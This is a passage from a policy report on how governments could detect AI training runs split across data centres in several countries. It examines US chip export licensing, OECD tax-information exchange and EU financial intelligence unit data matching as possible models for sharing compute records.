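The United States had previously tried to get this information more directly. The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers, which was still not final in March 2025, included a duty to identify customers, based on an order President Trump issued in January 2021, and a duty to report training, based on President Biden's Executive Order 14110. When Trump revoked Biden's order, the reporting duty lost its basis, but the 2021 order remained.

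In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security made a second proposal, also based on Executive Order 14110. It would have required American companies to report every quarter if they were carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months, or if they owned a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. At the speed assumed for the example run, that limit is about 100,000 H100s, far above the 11,600 at each site. An American developer would have had to report the whole run, but the bureau would have received no cluster reports from the three sites to check the developer's figures against. The bureau had not finalised this proposal either when Trump revoked the order.

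Export licensing continued after the change of government, with some reversals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different conditions for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the remote-access rule formally abolishes it.

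Meanwhile, the bureau began using licences to find out about cloud customers. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January made licences for certain chip exports to China conditional on the buyer checking its customers, to prevent unauthorised remote access. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must also give the bureau a list of intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba. They must do this even though no general law requires cloud companies to report their customers.

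The remote-access rule uses the same leverage in many more countries. The Commerce Department also introduced it quickly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department used a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual notice and consultation.

### How companies and governments have reacted

Some suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia had already said it would not sell to cloud companies that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms. A week after the rule took effect, sellers of Nvidia chips were telling smaller cloud companies that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers, according to a report by the broadcaster CNBC, based on two unnamed people and cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Thousands of Nvidia's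 B300 chips came up for resale, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and B300 rental prices fell by about 7 per cent in a month.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks suspended loans for related projects.

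This caution may well make it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips, but it also reduces what the bureau learns. If a supplier turns a customer away, nobody applies for a licence, and the bureau receives no record of who wanted the chips or how many. The customer may then look for computing power somewhere the bureau cannot see.

China has threatened countermeasures. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

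Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, at first signalled that it would cooperate. Its trade minister said on 18 November that operators should comply with the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government also asked Washington to clarify the requirements and promised to pass them on to 117 approved data-centre projects.

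By 1 December the government's position was more qualified. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). Five days later he told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the effects, because tens of thousands of Malaysian jobs could be at risk. He had also raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)). Anwar's distinction would weaken the rule as a source of information, because data centres with Chinese or other non-American investors are at least as likely to have Chinese customers as American-owned ones.

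### What the bureau would see of the example run

If the developer of the example run is Chinese, and all three providers use chips under US control and comply with the rule, the bureau would receive three applications naming the same customer. It could recognise that they might be parts of one training run without asking the governments of A, B and C for anything. The bureau would have less information if the example were slightly different.

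| Change to the example | Applications the bureau would receive |
|---|---|
| None | Three, all naming the developer |
| The developer rents through a local subsidiary in each country | Three, linked by the ultimate parent if the ownership checks find it |
| The provider in C uses chips outside US control | Two |
| Country C is the United States | Two |
| The developer says it is training a recommender system, and the providers believe it | None |
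| The developer uses 46 separate sites with 760 H100s each, and they do not count as linked | None |
| The developer has its headquarters in France | None for the rentals, though chips sent to the five countries may need a licence |

The rule controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The United States, which would supply the most information under this system, would therefore lack records from its own territory.

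The rule's treatment of the French developer leaves a bigger gap. Legal thresholds such as California's apply to developers regardless of nationality, and most of the companies that have trained the largest models are American. The rule doesn't treat their rentals as a problem, and it requires no information about them beyond the reports on chips sent to the five countries. Those reports might show that a company had acquired 11,600 H100s in Malaysia, but not what it used them for.

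Even where an application exists, it describes computing capacity rather than a training run. TPP measures speed, so the bureau would also have to know how long the customer used the chips to calculate the total computation. If a Chinese customer kept its 11,600 H100s for a year instead of 100 days, it could perform almost 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and exceed the legal threshold at one site. It might instead use the chips only to answer users' questions with a finished model.

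The bureau could close part of this gap through licence conditions. Because it decides case by case, it could require a data centre to report when each large job starts and ends and how much data leaves the site. These reports, combined with the customer's name and the number of chips, would give the bureau most of the records that Seferis and Fist's algorithms need.

Licence conditions don't help with chips that the bureau has lost track of. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, enough for several training runs as large as the largest in 2025. The estimate relies on market data that SemiAnalysis sells, but some of the evidence is public. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where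 the server was made, so the gap suggests that many servers reach China through other countries. Neither country's records show this gap on their own. Not all of these servers contain AI chips, because the trade category also includes ordinary servers.

### What other governments would learn

An export-control office in Washington might therefore recognise a Chinese developer's split run while the authorities in A, B and C each saw only their own part. The European Commission and California's attorney general would both find the information useful. But the rule's summary sets out the licence requirements and the duty to investigate customers, and mentions no arrangement for passing licence data to other authorities.

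The rule describes what could happen to countries that fail to cooperate. The Commerce Department will monitor which countries tolerate evasion, and will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. It may also temporarily bar foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion from receiving exports, or put them on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that US suppliers need a licence to sell to. These threats may persuade a government to police its data centres, at least if it depends on American chips. But it can do this properly only if it knows which companies have the chips and who rents them.

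On 1 December, Malaysia's trade minister said that the government had asked the United States for some of this information, namely a list of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, so that it could prevent the chips from being shipped to other countries (AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)). The request shows that the arrangement is one-sided, since the country receiving the chips is asking the country that licenses them who the importers are.

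A year earlier, the American senator Cotton (2025) had written to the commerce secretary proposing guidance and "information sharing, where appropriate" to help Malaysian officials examine who owns the country's many new data centres and find any Chinese involvement. The same ownership records could also link the customers in a split run. A list of chip importers would be less useful for this, because it would name the companies that own the chips, not the customers that rent them. To identify the customers, Malaysia would need the licence applications or records from its own data centres.

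## Exchange of tax information

Malaysia had to ask Washington which companies were importing Nvidia's chips, but tax authorities send each other comparable information every year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that drafts many international tax rules, reports on this automatic exchange of information (AEOI). According to its *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), Malaysia sent data on foreign residents' financial accounts to 87 other jurisdictions (countries or territories with their own tax systems, such as Jersey) in 2025. Singapore sent data to 86, and China and the United Arab Emirates to 81 each.

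Several governments whose data centres could host part of a split training run already send each other records about private companies' customers. They built this system because an older one, based on individual requests, had failed to uncover most hidden money.

### Requests about known taxpayers

In exchange on request, one tax authority answers another's question about a named case. The usual legal basis is Article 26 of the OECD Model Convention, a template for tax treaties between countries. Article 26 obliges treaty partners to exchange information that is "foreseeably relevant" to applying the treaty or enforcing their own tax laws. The asking authority must explain why it expects the information to matter. The OECD's commentary on the article excludes "fishing expeditions", which are speculative requests with no apparent link to an investigation. Since 2012 the commentary has also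 allowed questions about groups of unnamed taxpayers, provided the asking authority describes the group and gives reasons to think its members broke the law.

How to apply this test is still unsettled. *International tax transparency* (Brodie, 2026) reports that officials from around the world discussed the question at a conference in Montenegro in October 2026.

Requests are a weak tool because an authority has to know whom to ask about, and in which country. In *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, a review for the EU Tax Observatory, Parrinello (2026) notes that requests had to be based on a suspicion of non-compliance and often met political obstacles. Authorities had no grounds to suspect a taxpayer who had hidden money well. Before the reforms of the 2010s, more than 90 per cent of the financial wealth held in tax havens was not reported to the owners' tax authorities.

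Studies of bank deposits reach similar conclusions. Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023) summarise two of them. Johannesen and Zucman found in 2014 that exchange on request had limited success and that deposits shifted. Menkhoff and Miethe found in 2019, using newer data, that the effect had faded.

Requests remain useful for following up a lead. Developing countries sent 4,659 in 2024, 43 per cent more than in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries' Tax Info Requests* (2026). But requests cover few people. In 2024 authorities worldwide asked about at least 32,000 taxpayers, while automatic exchange covered 171 million accounts (OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025)).

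Suppose the developer of the example run declares the parts in countries A and B but hides the part in C. Country A knows the developer's name, but has no reason to ask C about it rather than any other country with large data centres. Evidence of a bank transfer to a provider in C would probably meet the test of foreseeable relevance. Without such evidence, A could try a group request covering every customer in C that rented more than 10,000 H100s. But renting chips is lawful, so C could fairly call this a fishing expedition.

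Requests are also slow compared with training, which takes 100 days in the example run. The OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency and effective exchange* (2026) reports that 39 closely monitored jurisdictions received more than 18,000 requests in 2023 and 2024 and answered 84 per cent of them within six months.

### One account under the Common Reporting Standard

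In automatic exchange, authorities send each other whole sets of records on a fixed schedule, without being asked. In 2014, the OECD and the G20 countries agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, which sets the rules for exchanging financial account information, and the first exchanges took place in 2017. The standard was modeled on FATCA, an American law that makes foreign banks report the accounts of US taxpayers.

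When a resident of Denmark opens a bank account in the Isle of Man, they sign a form stating their country of tax residence and their taxpayer number there. The bank must check that the form is plausible given what else it knows about the customer, such as their address.

If a company opens the account, the bank must also establish whether the company is active or passive. A company is active if less than half of its income comes from sources such as interest, dividends and rents, and less than half of its assets serve to produce such income. Otherwise it is passive, and the bank must identify its controlling persons, the people who ultimately own or control it, and establish where each is resident. The bank does not have to do this for an active company. The company declares which type it is, and the bank checks the declaration against what it knows.

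Each year the bank reports the balance, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to the tax authority of the Isle of Man. That authority sorts the reports by country of residence and sends the Danish ones to Denmark by 30 September of the following year. The Danish authority looks up the taxpayer number in its own register, or tries the name and date of birth if the number is missing. It can then compare the record with the person's tax return.

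Most of these steps would work for computing jobs. A provider in country C would ask the customer who it is and where it is based, and would record chips and hours instead of balances and interest. The provider would send the record to C's authority, which would forward it to the customer's home country. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar system. Both have the same weakness, because the record stays in C when the customer is a local subsidiary of a foreign company.

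The Common Reporting Standard solves this problem for passive companies by requiring their owners to be named. The same rule would fail for the example run if it were copied without changes. A subsidiary that rents 11,600 H100s and supplies computing to its parent earns its income from business, so it is an active company, and nobody would have to name its owner.

The definition of an owner would also have to change. Under the tax standard, controlling persons are always individuals, and if nobody holds a controlling share, the bank names a senior manager instead. A developer with many investors and three subsidiaries might therefore appear in the records as three unconnected local managers. The parent company is the owner that connects the three contracts. The US remote-access rule is a better model on this point because it already bases its licence requirement on the headquarters of a customer's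 ultimate parent.

### Treaties, safeguards and inspections

Nearly all of the 116 jurisdictions that exchange account data do so under two shared agreements. Separate agreements between every pair would number 6,670. The multilateral Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters gives jurisdictions the legal power to exchange tax information, and a second agreement between their competent authorities (the offices each country names to carry out exchanges) settles the details. All 116 jurisdictions use the same transmission system.

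The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, a body with over 170 members, supervises the system. Before a jurisdiction receives any data, the Forum assesses whether the jurisdiction will keep the data safe and use it only for the purposes in the agreement. The Forum repeats the assessment later, and a jurisdiction with serious problems must fix them before it can receive more data. Curaçao sent data to 78 partners in 2024 and to none in 2025, because it suspended exchanges while it reviewed its safeguards.

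A similar assessment would make it easier for country B to send A the details of a company's computing jobs. But limits on who may use the data can cause problems. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, asked 34 countries for national totals of the data they had received. Nineteen sent nothing, and some of them argued that the agreements let them share data only with tax authorities, even though totals identify no taxpayer. If A's AI authority collects computing records under a similar agreement, A's export-control office may not be allowed to see them. The countries would have to decide at the start which offices may use the records and for what purposes.

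The Global Forum has officials from member jurisdictions inspect each other's jurisdictions. The OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) reports that 114 of 118 jurisdictions had legal frameworks that were fully or substantially in place. Results were worse for practice, which the Forum had assessed in 108 jurisdictions, mostly in 2022. Of these, 68 were on track, 19 were partially compliant and 21 were non-compliant. The non-compliant jurisdictions generally sent data abroad each year, but they had no complete system for checking whether their banks had reported correctly.

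Through such checks, authorities identified about 1.9 million accounts that institutions had reported wrongly or not at all in 2022, and 1.8 million in 2023. Each figure is a little over 1 per cent of the accounts reported in a year and excludes undetected errors. Results from a second round of reviews, with visits to each jurisdiction, were due to be published in 2026.

For computing jobs, too, inspectors would have to check whether countries enforce their reporting laws, not just whether they have them. If country C required providers to report but never checked them, A and B would still receive a file from C every year. If the developer's name wasn't in it, they could easily conclude that the developer had no job in C.

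### Effects on hidden money

The latest global totals, for 2024, are 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion. For 2025, Regfollower, a tax news service, reports that Asian authorities received data on 76 million accounts holding €4.1 trillion.

These amounts are too high, because a bank files one report per account owner and each report gives the whole balance. When the Danish authority corrected for this, the total that individuals held in financial centres fell by 41 per cent. A similar error could affect computing records. If a data centre and a company that resells its capacity both report the same chips, a job of 4 × 10^25 FLOP appears as 8 × 10^25. A lawful run in two countries, with a true total of 8 × 10^25, would seem to exceed the threshold of 10^26. To remove duplicates, an authority would have to know which chips each report covers.

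Most studies measure the effect of automatic exchange through bank deposits, since governments keep individual records confidential. *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019) used Bank for International Settlements data on deposits that residents of one jurisdiction hold in another, for up to 47 jurisdictions between 2000 and 2019. Foreign deposits in financial centres fell by 24 per cent, or $410 billion, from 2008 to 2019. In a panel regression, which follows many pairs of jurisdictions over time, the start of automatic exchange was associated with a 22 per cent fall in deposits from outside the financial centres. Exchange on request was associated with a fall of about 10 per cent in its early years.

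Casi, Spengel and Stage's *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2020) also found that deposits in tax havens fell. Boas and colleagues put the fall at 12 to 35 per cent across four studies, including these two.

A fall in deposits is only indirect evidence of less evasion. Some of the money moved to countries outside the system, mainly the United States, and some went into other kinds of assets. Parrinello cites an estimate that 9 per cent of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, about $45 billion, went into British property, which the standard does not cover. Evasion can also fall without a fall in deposits, when an account stays where it is but is taxed because the authorities now know about it. Total offshore financial wealth has not fallen.

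Researchers tested this more directly with the Danish tax authority's own records and estimated that the exchange had closed about 70 per cent of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Denmark has a capable administration, and Parrinello does not expect every country to do as well.

Coverage is lower elsewhere. For five countries, Boas and colleagues compared reports of individuals' wealth in financial centres with independent estimates of that wealth. The reports covered 70 per cent of the estimated wealth on average, or 54 per cent if double-counting is as common in Britain, Germany and Spain as it is in Denmark.

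Results also depend heavily on the country where the money is. Parrinello cites a 2023 finding by Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues that the standard increased the return of money from havens by up to 73 per cent where enforcement was strong and had no effect where it was weak.

Tax authorities can tolerate this unevenness because each record is useful alone. If a Dane has three foreign accounts and Denmark learns of two, it can tax the income from those two. But an authority that receives two of the three records from the example run has no sign that anybody has crossed a threshold. An exchange that would count as a success in taxation could therefore miss most split runs.

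### Matching companies, and using the matches

A record is useful only if the receiving authority can tell whom it concerns. On average, authorities could match around 80 per cent of records to their own taxpayers in 2022, up from 68 per cent in 2019, according to Tax Notes (2023), partly because banks now collect more taxpayer numbers. Banks also supply dates of birth in nearly all cases.

Records of company accounts are harder to match, because companies have no date of birth and no company number is valid in every country. Foreign banks often lack the number a company has at home. Belgium matched 95 per cent of all its records but only 72 per cent of those for company accounts. In Germany the figures were 82 and 39 per cent. Denmark received usable information about the owners of passive companies for 60 per cent of the accounts concerned, and Britain for 59 per cent.

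The lower figures are the relevant ones for computing because the customers who rent thousands of chips are nearly always companies, whereas individuals directly held 97 per cent of the accounts in the 16 countries that Boas and colleagues studied. If the developer rents through a subsidiary in each of A, B and C, and the authorities have an independent 60 per cent chance of tracing each subsidiary to its parent, they would trace all three only 22 per cent of the time. At Germany's rate of 39 per cent, they would succeed 6 per cent of the time.

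This is probably too pessimistic. Subsidiaries of one group tend to give similar answers, so an authority that can trace one is more likely to trace the others. More importantly, officials would have a thousand large jobs a year to check instead of 171 million accounts, so they could spend days on each job and phone the provider if a form made no sense. A common company number would still save much of that work, and derivatives regulators already use one.

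Governments have published little about what they do with the tax records. Norway made limited use of them before 2022, because they came too late, did not clearly identify the owner or the type of product, or gave uncertain amounts. It has since concentrated on wealthy people. Belgium uses the data to look for large-scale fraud.

Comparing records with declarations is also difficult. Slovenian taxpayers had declared only 19.7 per cent of the accounts that foreign authorities reported for 2023, but some of the rest may be accounts they had no duty to declare. Britain estimated that 4 per cent of the people it could match had declared too little foreign income in 2018–19, at a cost of about £0.3 billion in tax. An AI authority would face similar discrepancies, because providers' records would also include a developer's experiments before the final run.

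### Who files the report

Parrinello describes a 2025 study by Bomare and Collin of leaked account data from a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank did not have to report 81 per cent of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there, because the standard let it leave the reporting to customers such as investment funds and trust companies. Some of these firms belonged to the people whose money they were supposed to report. Parrinello recommends that banks report every account they maintain.

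The same could happen in a data centre. An operator in country C might rent 11,600 H100s to a small cloud company, which then rents them to the developer. If C's rules required only the small company to report, the developer could buy or set up such a company and report its own jobs. To prevent this, the operator would have to report every large block of chips, including those it rents to other providers. This would create duplicate reports that are tedious to remove, but they would do less harm than a missing report.

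People also arrange their affairs to stay outside the definitions. Some may call a passive company active, and Boas and colleagues cite a warning that relatives can divide an account's ownership so that each share falls below the level at which a bank must report it. A developer could similarly split a training run into jobs that each fall below a reporting threshold. Tax authorities have an advantage because the accounts still exist the next year, when the authorities may have closed the loophole, whereas a developer will have finished training by then.

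### Intermediaries without a fixed place

Banks need a licence in each place where they operate, so it is clear which government they report to. This is less clear for crypto exchanges, which may have customers all over the world and an office almost anywhere. The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, published in 2022, extends automatic exchange of tax information to them. Crypto exchanges and similar firms must identify their users and report transactions to one tax authority, which passes the records on to the users' countries of residence.

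The framework determines which authority a firm reports to by ranking the firm's possible links to a country. Tax residence comes first, followed by where the firm is incorporated, where its managers run it from, and where it has a regular place of business. A firm with links to several countries only has to report in the one where its link ranks highest.

The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) took effect in the first jurisdictions on 1 January 2026, and they will exchange the first records in 2027. FinTech Global's *The CARF deadline crypto firms cannot afford to miss* (2026) counts about 76 committed jurisdictions. About 46, including Britain, Japan and all EU members, plan to start exchanging by 2027, and about 29, including Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, in 2028. The United States is aiming for 2029. Some governments seem to have postponed their start, since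 the OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025) listed 52 for 2027. No records have been exchanged yet, so there is no evidence of how well the framework works.

A data centre has an obvious location, so the country it is in is the natural one to collect its records. The crypto rules are more relevant to online marketplaces and resellers, which may own no chips but rent them out in a dozen countries. Ranking their links to different countries would ensure that each one reports to at least one country. However, if a reseller based in country A supplied the chips in country C, its report would go to A, and C would know about the job only if the data centre there also reported it.

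The framework also shows that such an exchange can take years to set up. Five years will have passed between its publication and the first exchange, even though the tax authorities already had a treaty, a transmission system and a supervisory body, none of which AI authorities have.

### A run has no tax residence

Tax exchange depends on knowing which country should receive a record. People and companies have a tax residence, and that country has a claim on their income and a reason to read the record. A training run has no equivalent of tax residence. The country where the developer is headquartered has a claim to the run's records, but so do the countries that host parts of the run and any country where the developer will sell the model. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to models on the European market wherever they were trained. While training is under way, no provider can know where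 the model will be sold.

Sending records to the customer's home country is the simplest rule, but customers can exploit it by choosing which country that is. Some countries sell citizenship for as little as $100,000, and a bank that accepts the new passport as proof of residence sends its report there. Langenmayr and Zyska, whom Parrinello cites, found that tax-haven deposits from countries with such schemes rose by about 50 per cent after the schemes began. A company can get a new home country for even less. The developer could put a holding company in a country with no AI law, and the records from A, B and C would all go to an office with no reason to examine them.

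Alternatively, every participating country could receive every record above the reporting floor. This would be impractical for 171 million bank accounts but is manageable for a thousand computing jobs, and the authorities in A, B and C would each have records of all three parts of the run. But many more governments would see information about the business of law-abiding companies.

Timing is a further difficulty. If computing records followed the tax calendar, they would arrive long after the example run had ended.

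| Dates of the 100-day run | When foreign records arrive | Delay after training ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 April 2027 | By 30 September 2028 | Almost 18 months |
| 23 September to 31 December 2027 | By 30 September 2028 | 9 months |
| 12 November 2027 to 19 February 2028 | Half by 30 September 2028, half by 30 September 2029 | 7 and 19 months |

In the last case, annual totals could hide the run even if all three countries cooperated fully. Each site performs 2 × 10^25 FLOP in each calendar year, so the records for either year add up to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the threshold. Records of computing jobs would need start and end dates, and authorities would have to add up the computation across years.

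The annual cycle suits taxation because a debt that an authority discovers two years late is still owed, with interest. Late records of computing jobs could still help an authority check a developer's declaration or impose a fine, but they would come too late for it to intervene before the model existed. Cloud companies could report from their billing data every month. If countries then passed the records on within two weeks, A, B and C could see one another's parts of the run by about the middle of its second month.

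## Financial intelligence units and the matching of suspicious cases

Tax authorities exchange records of foreign accounts once a year. Financial intelligence units exchange far fewer records, but can do so as soon as one of them suspects something. Units in the European Union can also find out that two countries are interested in the same person before either reveals the person's name.

### From a bank's report to a case file

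Suppose a café owner deposits cash three times a week, always slightly less than the amount the bank has to report, and sends most of it abroad the next day. If the bank's staff suspect a crime, they must send a suspicious-transaction report to their country's financial intelligence unit, but they don't have to work out whether a crime took place.

An analyst at the unit checks whether other banks have reported the same person and searches official records. A 2024 directive gives units in the EU direct access to bank account registers, tax records and police databases, according to Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026). The analyst can also ask the bank for more information. If the evidence points to a crime, the unit sends a case file to the police or prosecutors.

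The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes three models of financial intelligence unit. Administrative units analyse reports and pass them on, police units can investigate cases themselves, and hybrid units combine the two. The EDPS's *Opinion 5/2020* (2020) adds that banks receive no feedback on their reports. The EDPS regards this as a safeguard because it keeps information about possible offences away from private companies, but it also prevents banks from learning which of their reports were useful.

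### Requests, unasked reports and consent

Most units belong to the Egmont Group, which has 186 members according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*. Members accept the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. One of these, Recommendation 40, covers cooperation outside the formal channels of mutual legal assistance and extradition. The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) apply it to daily work.

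A unit that sends a request must describe the case, give its reasons and explain the link to the country it is asking. The other unit should search its own country's records as it would for a domestic case. The principles encourage it to send at least a partial or negative answer within 30 business days. It may refuse if the asking unit cannot protect the information or rarely cooperates in return, but not because of bank secrecy or because the asking unit is a different type of office. A similar rule on office types would help with computing records, which an AI office might hold in country A, an export-control office in B and the police in C.

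Thirty business days is about six weeks. If a provider in A reported the example run after a month and A's authority spent two weeks on the report, the answers from B and C would arrive around day 86 of a 100-day run. One follow-up question could use up the remaining two weeks.

A financial intelligence unit that writes to several countries at once must explain what connects them and should not send requests to long distribution lists. The same rule applied to AI training would rule out asking every country with large data centres about one developer.

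In spontaneous exchange, one authority sends another a record it thinks the other needs, without being asked. For example, a provider in country A might report a customer whose servers send very large files to an address in country B. A's authority could forward this report to B even if nobody in B had noticed anything unusual, which is a considerable advantage over exchange on request when a run is split.

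Units send this information over the Egmont Secure Web, an encrypted network for authorised staff, or an equally secure one. The receiving unit may use the information only for the agreed purpose, and needs the sender's consent before giving it to another authority. The sender should normally consent, and unless it explicitly refuses, the receiving unit may assume that it agrees to sharing with the authorities named in the request.

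This rule could prevent A's AI regulator from learning that the example run exceeds the legal threshold. If B and C each tell A's authority about the developer's job, the authority knows of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total. It needs consent from both countries to give that figure to a separate AI regulator in A. If C refuses, the authority can report only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Under the Egmont principles, a unit may refuse consent when the intended use falls outside its own country's money-laundering rules. By analogy, C could refuse if it had no AI law.

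The Egmont Group calls its principles binding and has a procedure for members that seriously violate them. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) calls them non-binding in its *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2026). Both descriptions are defensible, since the principles are a condition of membership but not law.

### How two units find a shared subject

Like a tax authority, a financial intelligence unit must know which country to ask. The survey *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the signs of a crime are often spread over several organisations that cannot link them because privacy rules limit large-scale data matching. EU units partly solve this problem with Ma3tch, a tool in FIU.net, the network they use to exchange information.

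*fintracer and friends* (2023) describes Ma3tch as a tool for private set intersection, which finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the others. FCInet, a similar network for tax authorities and financial investigators, also uses Ma3tch. Each organisation chooses which data to include, and software turns them into a filter that has codes in place of identities. The organisations can then look for matches without putting their data in a central database. If two units have a match, one sends the other an ordinary request for details.

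*Privacy by design and anonymisation techniques in action* (Balboni and Macenaite, 2013) examines the use of Ma3tch in FIU.net from a data protection perspective. The title refers to anonymisation, but FCInet makes the weaker claim that the data are pseudonymised. Someone with the key or enough outside information can trace pseudonymised data, unlike anonymous data, back to a person.

### Matching the customers of A, B and C

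Countries A, B and C could do the same with computing customers. Each authority would list large customers by company registration number and put each number through a hash function, which always turns the same number into the same code and is impractical to reverse. If the developer rents under its own name everywhere, its code will appear on all three lists. The authorities would then open a case, exchange chip counts and dates, and calculate a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

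Hashing alone would not keep the other customers secret, because company numbers are public. An official in B could hash every number in A's company register, perhaps five million, within seconds and then look for each hash on A's list. Private set intersection is safer because neither side can read the other's full list. But few companies rent 10,000 chips at a time, so B could add all the likely ones to its own list and see which match. To prevent this, the countries would need a rule that every entry come from a provider's report, and auditors to check the lists.

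They would also have to decide which customers to list. Financial intelligence units deal mainly with people somebody has reported, so a match between two units' records is informative. A list of all large computing customers would produce many innocent matches, since big companies rent computing power in several countries.

If the authorities listed only suspicious customers, a match would require two providers to become suspicious independently. Suppose each of the three providers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing something odd about its part of the run. At least two would notice in about 22 per cent of cases. If each authority instead compared its suspicious customers with the full customer lists of the other two, one suspicion would be enough, and the chance of a match would rise to about 66 per cent. The 30 per cent is only an illustration, but the second method does better at any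 realistic rate. It also keeps most lawful customers out of the results, because a match still requires at least one report of suspicion.

### When names or companies differ

A hash function turns "Example AI Ltd" and "Example AI Limited" into completely different codes. Approximate matching can handle spelling variations, but if the developer rents through a separate company in each country, the three lists have no customer in common.

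The authorities could add parent companies and beneficial owners to the lists, but they would find a match only if at least two providers had recorded the same parent or owner.

Another approach is to trace payments between accounts. *fintracer and friends* describes this as harder to do on a large scale than comparing lists, and recommends an algorithm called FinTracer, which uses encrypted data to search from one account to the next across institutions. Applied to a split run, it might show that three apparently unrelated customers all receive their money from one company. But the search has to start from something investigators already suspect.

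### Why Europol had to give up FIU.net

Europol, the EU's police agency, used to run FIU.net's technical systems. As the EDPS explains in its annual report for 2019, the law allows Europol to process personal data only about certain categories of people. People named in suspicious-transaction reports would have had to count as suspects for Europol to process their data. But financial intelligence units work before any criminal investigation begins, so the police may never have heard of the café owner when a bank reports them.

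National law determines whether such a person counts as a suspect, so the EDPS consulted a board of European data protection authorities. In September 2019 the board concluded that there was no way to consistently ensure that Europol had the power to process everything in the network. On 19 December the EDPS banned Europol from running it, but suspended the ban for a year because the network was important and needed a new operator.

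The European Commission planned to take over FIU.net if nobody else was ready to run it by the end of 2020. It now manages the network and must hand it over to the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) by 10 July 2027, under the provision reproduced in Springflod's *Article 73 Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024).

A network for computing records could run into the same problem, because its records would include the names and birth dates of company owners, nearly all of them law-abiding. A police or intelligence agency may have no legal power to hold data on people whom nobody suspects, even if its secure computers would make it a convenient host. The countries would have to settle this before exchanging any records.

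### From case-by-case sharing to fixed criteria

An upgraded version of FIU.net with faster exchange and matching went live on 3 February 2025, according to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025). In July 2026 AMLA completed common templates for every kind of exchange between units and sent them to the Commission for adoption. Units have until 10 July 2028 to fully integrate the templates into the network, according to AMLA (2026).

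The templates also change the rule on consent to pass information on. Until now, units have often asked for permission case by case, which causes delays. The sender will now, by default, let the receiving unit pass information to any competent authority in its country, and must give reasons for any tighter limit. If A, B and C had adopted this rule, C would have to justify withholding its part of the total.

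AMLA is also drafting rules on when a suspicious-transaction report concerns another EU country. The criteria are objective and use structured data, so FIU.net could apply them automatically (AMLA, 2026). A unit would forward either the full report or a set of key data. AMLA's consultation on the rules ran until 6 October, according to International Adviser's *AMLA consults on new rules for cross-border information exchanges*. *Annex XI Planning on RTS/ITS/GL* (2026), published by Malta's unit, the FIAU, schedules the final draft for the fourth quarter of 2026.

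The same approach would suit computing. If a provider in country A reported a suspicious job, software could forward the report to any country where the customer's parent company is based, where the payments come from or where the data goes. Officials in country A would no longer have to decide whether to share the report, though the system would still depend on the provider choosing to report the job.

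### Delays and missing figures

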